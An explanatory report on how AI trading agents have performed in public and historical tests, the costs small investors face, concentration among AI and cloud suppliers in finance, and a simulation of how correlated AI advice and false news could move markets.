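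AI models trading real money in public tests have mostly lost money. In October 2025, the research company Nof1 gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives, with the option of using borrowed money. After just over two weeks, two had made a profit and four had lost between roughly 30% and 60%. 孙 (2026), in *AI代理炒股可自主下单 投资者高枕无忧？*, reports that in tests that began that month, the models made money in only six of 32 results. Lee (2026), in *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing*, found in May that losses were still the general pattern.

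If each of the 32 results were a coin toss, six or fewer would be profitable about once in 3,700 tries. But models that trade the same market in the same weeks tend to win and lose together, so the results amount to far fewer than 32 independent tests. Two weeks of trading with borrowed money also poorly represents how a careful person would invest. 孙's claim that no study has shown AI to improve returns is too strong, given the evidence from hedge funds.

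Longer tests have to use historical data. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025), Li, Kim, Cucuringu and colleagues tested strategies over about two decades and more than 100 companies, and allowed for trading costs. Earlier studies had often reported good results from a few well-known companies over a few months. Shares in a company as famous as Tesla have probably risen, so a model that tends to buy will look skilful when tested on them. In the longer, broader test, most of the apparent advantage disappeared. The strategies were too cautious when markets rose, so they fell behind an investor who just held the shares, and too aggressive when markets fell.

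Another weakness of historical tests is that they usually overstate how well language models perform. The training data of a model trained on text from 2024 may include information about which companies did well in 2015. This makes the poor long-run results more convincing, because the models did badly even with this possible advantage.

Trading costs cause much of the loss when a strategy trades often. Lopez-Lira and Tang, in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, found that a model's reading of news headlines predicted the next day's returns, mostly for smaller companies and after bad news. If a correct forecast earns 0.10% before costs on each purchase and sale, a trader keeps 0.04% in a large company with a 0.06% spread but loses 0.40% in a small one with a 0.50% spread. Profiting from bad news also requires selling short, which is harder for individuals. Lopez-Lira and Tang also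 found that the strategy's returns declined as language models spread, much as Shimao's theory of AI upgrades predicts.

All of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier. Robinhood's customers can choose GPT-6 models, which are considerably more capable and probably make fewer elementary mistakes, such as trading too much. The old failures are therefore weak evidence about what agents can do now. But professionals have the new models too, and better forecasts help an individual beat the market only if they improve faster than the professionals' forecasts.

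It will also take a long time to find out whether an AI agent can beat the market. Suppose an agent truly beats it by two percentage points a year, and its yearly results vary around that by 10 points. An investor would need about 100 years of results to distinguish its skill from luck with the usual statistical test. Even with a 10-point advantage, it would take four years. Robinhood's customers had been using agents for about six months by the end of November 2026, so the success of any winning agent advertised at this stage is mostly luck.

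### Where a small investor might have an edge

Small investors have one advantage because their trades don't move prices. Suppose a forecast about a tiny company is worth 5%, but investors can put in only $50,000 before the price catches up. The most anyone can earn is $2,500. That wouldn't pay for a hedge fund analyst's time, but it might suit an individual whose agent costs a few dollars to run. But AI also lowers the cost of analysis for large firms. A large firm could use agents to study thousands of tiny companies, making opportunities that used to be too small for it worth taking.

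Data are another cost. Robinhood's customers can subscribe to outside data services for their agents, mostly for $5 to $30 a month. A planned satellite imagery service at $10 a month is unlikely to be as good as the car park images that helped short sellers in the 2010s, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. And if thousands of subscribers receive the same pictures at the same time, the share price will probably adjust before most of them can profit.

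Even a cheap subscription is expensive for a small account. The table shows what share of an account it takes up each year.

| Money in the account | One $10-a-month service | One $30-a-month service |
|---|---|---|
| $1,700 | 7.1% | 21% |
| $10,000 | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| $100,000 | 0.12% | 0.36% |

The average agent account would have to beat the market by about seven percentage points a year just to cover the cost of the cheaper service. Small investors face the same fixed-cost problem that keeps small firms from buying a $10 million AI system, at a thousandth of the scale or less.

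If agents gave individuals an edge, their orders would cost more to fill. The Information points out that wholesalers might pay Robinhood less for orders from fast, well-informed agents. In the earlier example, a wholesaler broke even by charging retail customers 0.48 cents a share when 1% of their orders were informed. If successful agents raised the proportion of informed orders to 3%, the wholesaler would have to charge 1.44 cents. People who still chose their own shares would pay the higher charge too, unless the wholesaler could tell their orders from the agents'.

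## Does cheap AI shift power to the companies that supply it?

If cheap AI let small funds and individuals compete with the largest firms, trading would be spread among more participants, but most of them would rent their models, data and computing power from the same few companies. Suppose 100 small firms each do 1% of the trading. The HHI for trading is 100. If 50 of the firms rent their model from one supplier, 30 from a second and 20 from a third, the HHI for suppliers is 3,800.

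Suppliers in that position could charge more. A failure or mistake at one of them could also affect thousands of investors on the same day. If their models tended to recommend the same shares, investment could become concentrated in a few listed companies.

### How few suppliers there are

The IMF has warned that smaller firms that rent AI may find it hard to leave their supplier. Its figures also show a growing risk of interruption. Disruptions to cloud services, which rent out computing power over the internet, lasted about 205 hours in 2023, up from about 134 in 2022.

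The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial regulators, describes the generative AI supply chain as running from chips through cloud computing, training data and models to applications. Chips are the most concentrated part, according to its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). Large technology companies increasingly sell several parts together, such as a model that runs best on their own cloud, which makes either one more expensive to replace. A financial firm often has to choose between renting a leading model and using no generative AI.

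British regulators have the best figures on supplier concentration. According to the FSB, the three most-used model suppliers accounted for 18% of the model suppliers that firms named in 2022 and 44% in 2024. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) puts the top three at 73% for cloud services and 33% for data. About 100 firms completed the Bank's 2026 survey, and three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships they listed, according to 凤凰网's *英国央行调查：80%金融机构已用AI智能体，仅2%赋予高自主权* (2026). Outside companies supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, a figure also reported in Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). Only 24% of firms said they understood those outside systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own safety assurances.

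These percentages count relationships, not money or use. A firm that does 95% of its work with one model and occasionally tests two others has three relationships, so the figures may understate how much firms depend on the leading supplier.

Garvey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed financial firms around the world for the *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* and found that 76% used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's, 35% Anthropic's and 15% DeepSeek's. These add up to 183%, so the average firm used nearly two of these suppliers. More than half of the firms spent under $100,000 a year on AI, which is about the price of the cheap system in the earlier break-even example.

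### What a supplier could charge

Having few suppliers doesn't automatically give any of them much power over prices. The firm with $500 million in that example earns an extra $5 million a year from a system that costs $100,000. Suppose a rival supplier offers a slightly worse system at the same price that would earn the firm $4.5 million, and switching would take $200,000 of staff time. The firm would make $4.2 million after costs in the first year if it switched, so its present supplier could charge up to $800,000 before the firm would be better off leaving.

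If the rival's system earned $4.95 million and switching were free, the limit would be $150,000. Two equally good suppliers that customers can easily switch between may have less power than ten whose products are hard to replace.

### A simulated market of AI-managed portfolios

Suppliers could also affect the market through the trades their models lead people to make. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated a market in which AI agents manage household investments. The households can hold cash and shares in 20 large American companies, treated as equal in size. Kohli built the companies' underlying returns from blocks of real daily returns between 1990 and 2022. The agents' trades then push prices above or below the path those returns imply. In the main version, agents manage 5% of the market, far more than they do today.

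Every day, each agent forms a view of which companies will do well. If its client opens a chat, which happens more often after big market moves, the agent updates its target mix of shares. It then runs an automatic risk check and trades the same day.

Kohli assumed that 40% of the variation in agents' views comes from the client's circumstances, 29% from judgements that all suppliers' models share, and 31% from the particular supplier's model. The shared part rests on an estimate in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of language models that trade in simulated markets. The average correlation between two clients' views is then:

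average correlation = 0.29 + 0.31 × H

H is the HHI divided by 10,000, which is also the chance that two randomly chosen clients use the same supplier. One supplier had 80.5% of the world's chatbot use in September 2026, which gives an H of 0.66 and an average correlation of 0.49. However many millions of clients there are, their combined views would then vary as much as those of about two independent investors (1 divided by 0.49). The equivalent number of investors is 2.7 for business customers, among whom three suppliers took 88% of spending on models. Even with a huge number of tiny suppliers it would be only 3.5, because their models would still produce many of the same judgements.

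### Why a single supplier didn't cause index-wide selling

In the simulation, a market with two independent opinions did not crash more easily. Kohli found that when agents managed 5% of the market, their trades pushed the index of all 20 companies down by at least 1.41% in the worst 1% of five-day periods. The fall grew as agents managed more money, but it was no larger when all clients used one supplier than when their views were independent.

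When agents act on their views about companies, they mostly move money between shares. If every agent prefers Apple to Walmart, they all sell Walmart and buy Apple, and the index hardly changes. The index falls when agents sell shares of every company at once, which they do because of the risk check. Half of the agents limit the volatility of their client's portfolio. For a client with 60% in shares the limit is 12%, so if the portfolio's volatility rises to 16%, the agent cuts her holdings to three-quarters of their normal size. Under another rule, 30% of agents halve the holdings after a 15% loss. All the agents calculate volatility from the same prices, so they sell together whichever model they use.

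Similar views may even soften a general sell-off slightly. In the model, the effect on a price grows with the square root of the unfilled orders, so each extra order moves the price less. Suppose agents have pushed Apple up by 10 with net purchases of 100, and Walmart down by 10 with net sales of 100. If they then sell 44 more of each, Apple's price effect drops to √56, or 7.5, and Walmart's goes to −√144, or −12. The average effect falls from 0 to about −2.3. If they had started without these positions, selling 44 of each would have pushed both prices down by √44, or 6.6.

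The table shows how three changes affected the worst index falls and crowding, which is how far agents pushed individual companies' prices apart.

| Change to the simulated market | Worst index falls | Crowding |
|---|---|---|
| Clients spread over more suppliers | −1% | −1% |
| Advice more personal to each client | +5% | −10% |
| Slower selling, varied risk rules and a cap on agents' trading | −64% | −24% |

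The simulation supports a narrower conclusion than Kohli's claim that relying on a few models causes crowding in individual shares. Crowding rose by 36% when agents acted more strongly on their views, and fell when the advice was more personal. Spreading clients over more suppliers made no detectable difference in the main version, and reduced crowding by only about 5% when agents acted more strongly on their views. Some tendencies the agents share, such as expecting recent price rises to continue, don't depend on the supplier.

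The results for index-wide selling depend on the risk rules that Kohli wrote into the program. The agents are formulas with correlated views, not language models, and no other investors buy what the agents sell too cheaply. If real agents used their own judgment instead of a rule to decide when to sell everything, a shared model could affect the whole index much more.

### When one supplier's model is wrong

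Kohli gave agents five days of false bad news. When the news reached every supplier's model, the agents pushed the index down by about 1.2% with one dominant supplier and about 1.3% with ten equal ones. Concentration mattered directly when the news reached only one supplier's model, because the damage depended on how many clients that supplier had.

| Supplier that received the false news | Fall in the index |
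|---|---|
| One with 80% of clients | 1.05% |
| One with 40% of clients | 0.67% |
| One with 10% of clients | 0.19% |

Having many suppliers therefore protects the market against a fault or an attack at one of them, but not against a false story that reaches all their models. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* reports experiments in which language models from Anthropic and Google traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. When the models received neutral commentary, prices stayed closer to the asset's true value than in a market of random traders alone. Misleading commentary sent to all the models could leave the market worse than one with only random traders. A news service or data company that supplies most AI traders could thus be as important as the company that makes the model.

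### Different models, same trades

Counting suppliers can also give a misleading picture of how varied the trading is. *Penalize the Common Trade* (2026) gives the example of two funds whose teams build different types of model but train them on similar prices and company filings, with similar goals. It argues that regulators and funds should therefore compare trades, not model designs.

The variety of models behind trades can also disappear because some models trade more readily than others, according to *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026). Suppose half of investors use a model that recommends trading on a piece of news and half use one that recommends waiting. The HHI for users is 5,000, but the HHI for active traders is 10,000 because all the orders that day come from users of one model.

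There is little evidence from real markets. Chen, Sialm and Xu found that AI-driven hedge funds' returns moved together less than other funds' did, though an earlier draft reported the opposite. Even the newer result is weak evidence about investors who rent the same chatbot, because funds that advertise AI strategies have probably built much of their own software. The FSB found little evidence in 2025 that AI had made trades similar enough to affect markets, but noted that regulators had no direct measure of this.

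### Do language models prefer large companies?

If chatbots keep naming famous companies when people ask which shares to buy, a few AI suppliers could steer money towards a few listed companies. *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) tested several language models and found that most preferred companies with a higher market value, some much more strongly than others. It attributes the preference to training data, which contain far more text about large companies.

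In a small experiment, *Beyond the Reported Cutoff* (2025) asked GPT-4o to answer "buy", "sell" or "do not have enough knowledge" about companies between 2018 and 2023. The model was more likely to answer "buy" for large companies and "do not have enough knowledge" for small ones. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) also found a bias towards companies with a lot of media coverage. It warns of a feedback loop in which investment makes these companies more prominent, so later models recommend them even more.

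AI recommendations would increase market concentration only if they gave large companies more than their share of the market, since an index fund also puts most of its money into large companies. Suppose AI users own 1% of the American market and put 40% of their money into the six largest companies, which made up about 24% of the market in 2024. The extra 16 percentage points would equal 0.16% of the market's value, or about 0.7% of the value of those six companies. If buying 1% of a company raises its price by about 2.5%, as estimated earlier, their shares would rise by about 1.7%. Robinhood's agent accounts held only about $250 million in October 2026, so their effect must be far smaller.

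Other habits of language models could work against the effect. *Your AI, Not Your View* found that most models favoured a contrarian argument over the idea that rising shares will keep rising, which would steer people away from companies whose prices had already risen sharply. But Kohli cites research in which language models expected recent returns to continue about three times as strongly as people did. All three studies of company size tested models from 2025 or earlier. A newer model that looks up a small company's accounts before answering may be less likely to default to well-known companies.

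### Open models and switching

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so no supplier can cut off a firm that has a copy. Such models also limit what other suppliers can charge, because customers have a cheap alternative. The FSB counted six open-source models among the 25 best on a popular ranking in July 2025, and the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says their abilities have continued to grow.

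A firm that downloads a model still needs somewhere to run it. The three largest cloud companies serve more than 80% of the financial firms that Garvey and colleagues surveyed, so many users of open-weight models would trade dependence on an AI company for more dependence on a cloud company. A firm can avoid both by running a smaller model on its own computers, but that model may be less capable.

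Switching between rented models is easy for an individual but harder for a firm that has connected an agent to its records, trading software and compliance checks. Even individuals may not switch quickly. When ChatGPT went down, retail investors' trades nearly stopped matching its analysis of earnings calls, which suggests that few of them turned to another model that day.

In June 2026 the FSB proposed that financial firms manage the risk of relying on a few AI suppliers and plan for interruptions, according to Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*. A fund could prepare for an interruption by testing a second model. An individual whose agent stops working while she holds a risky position would have to notice the failure and sell the shares herself.
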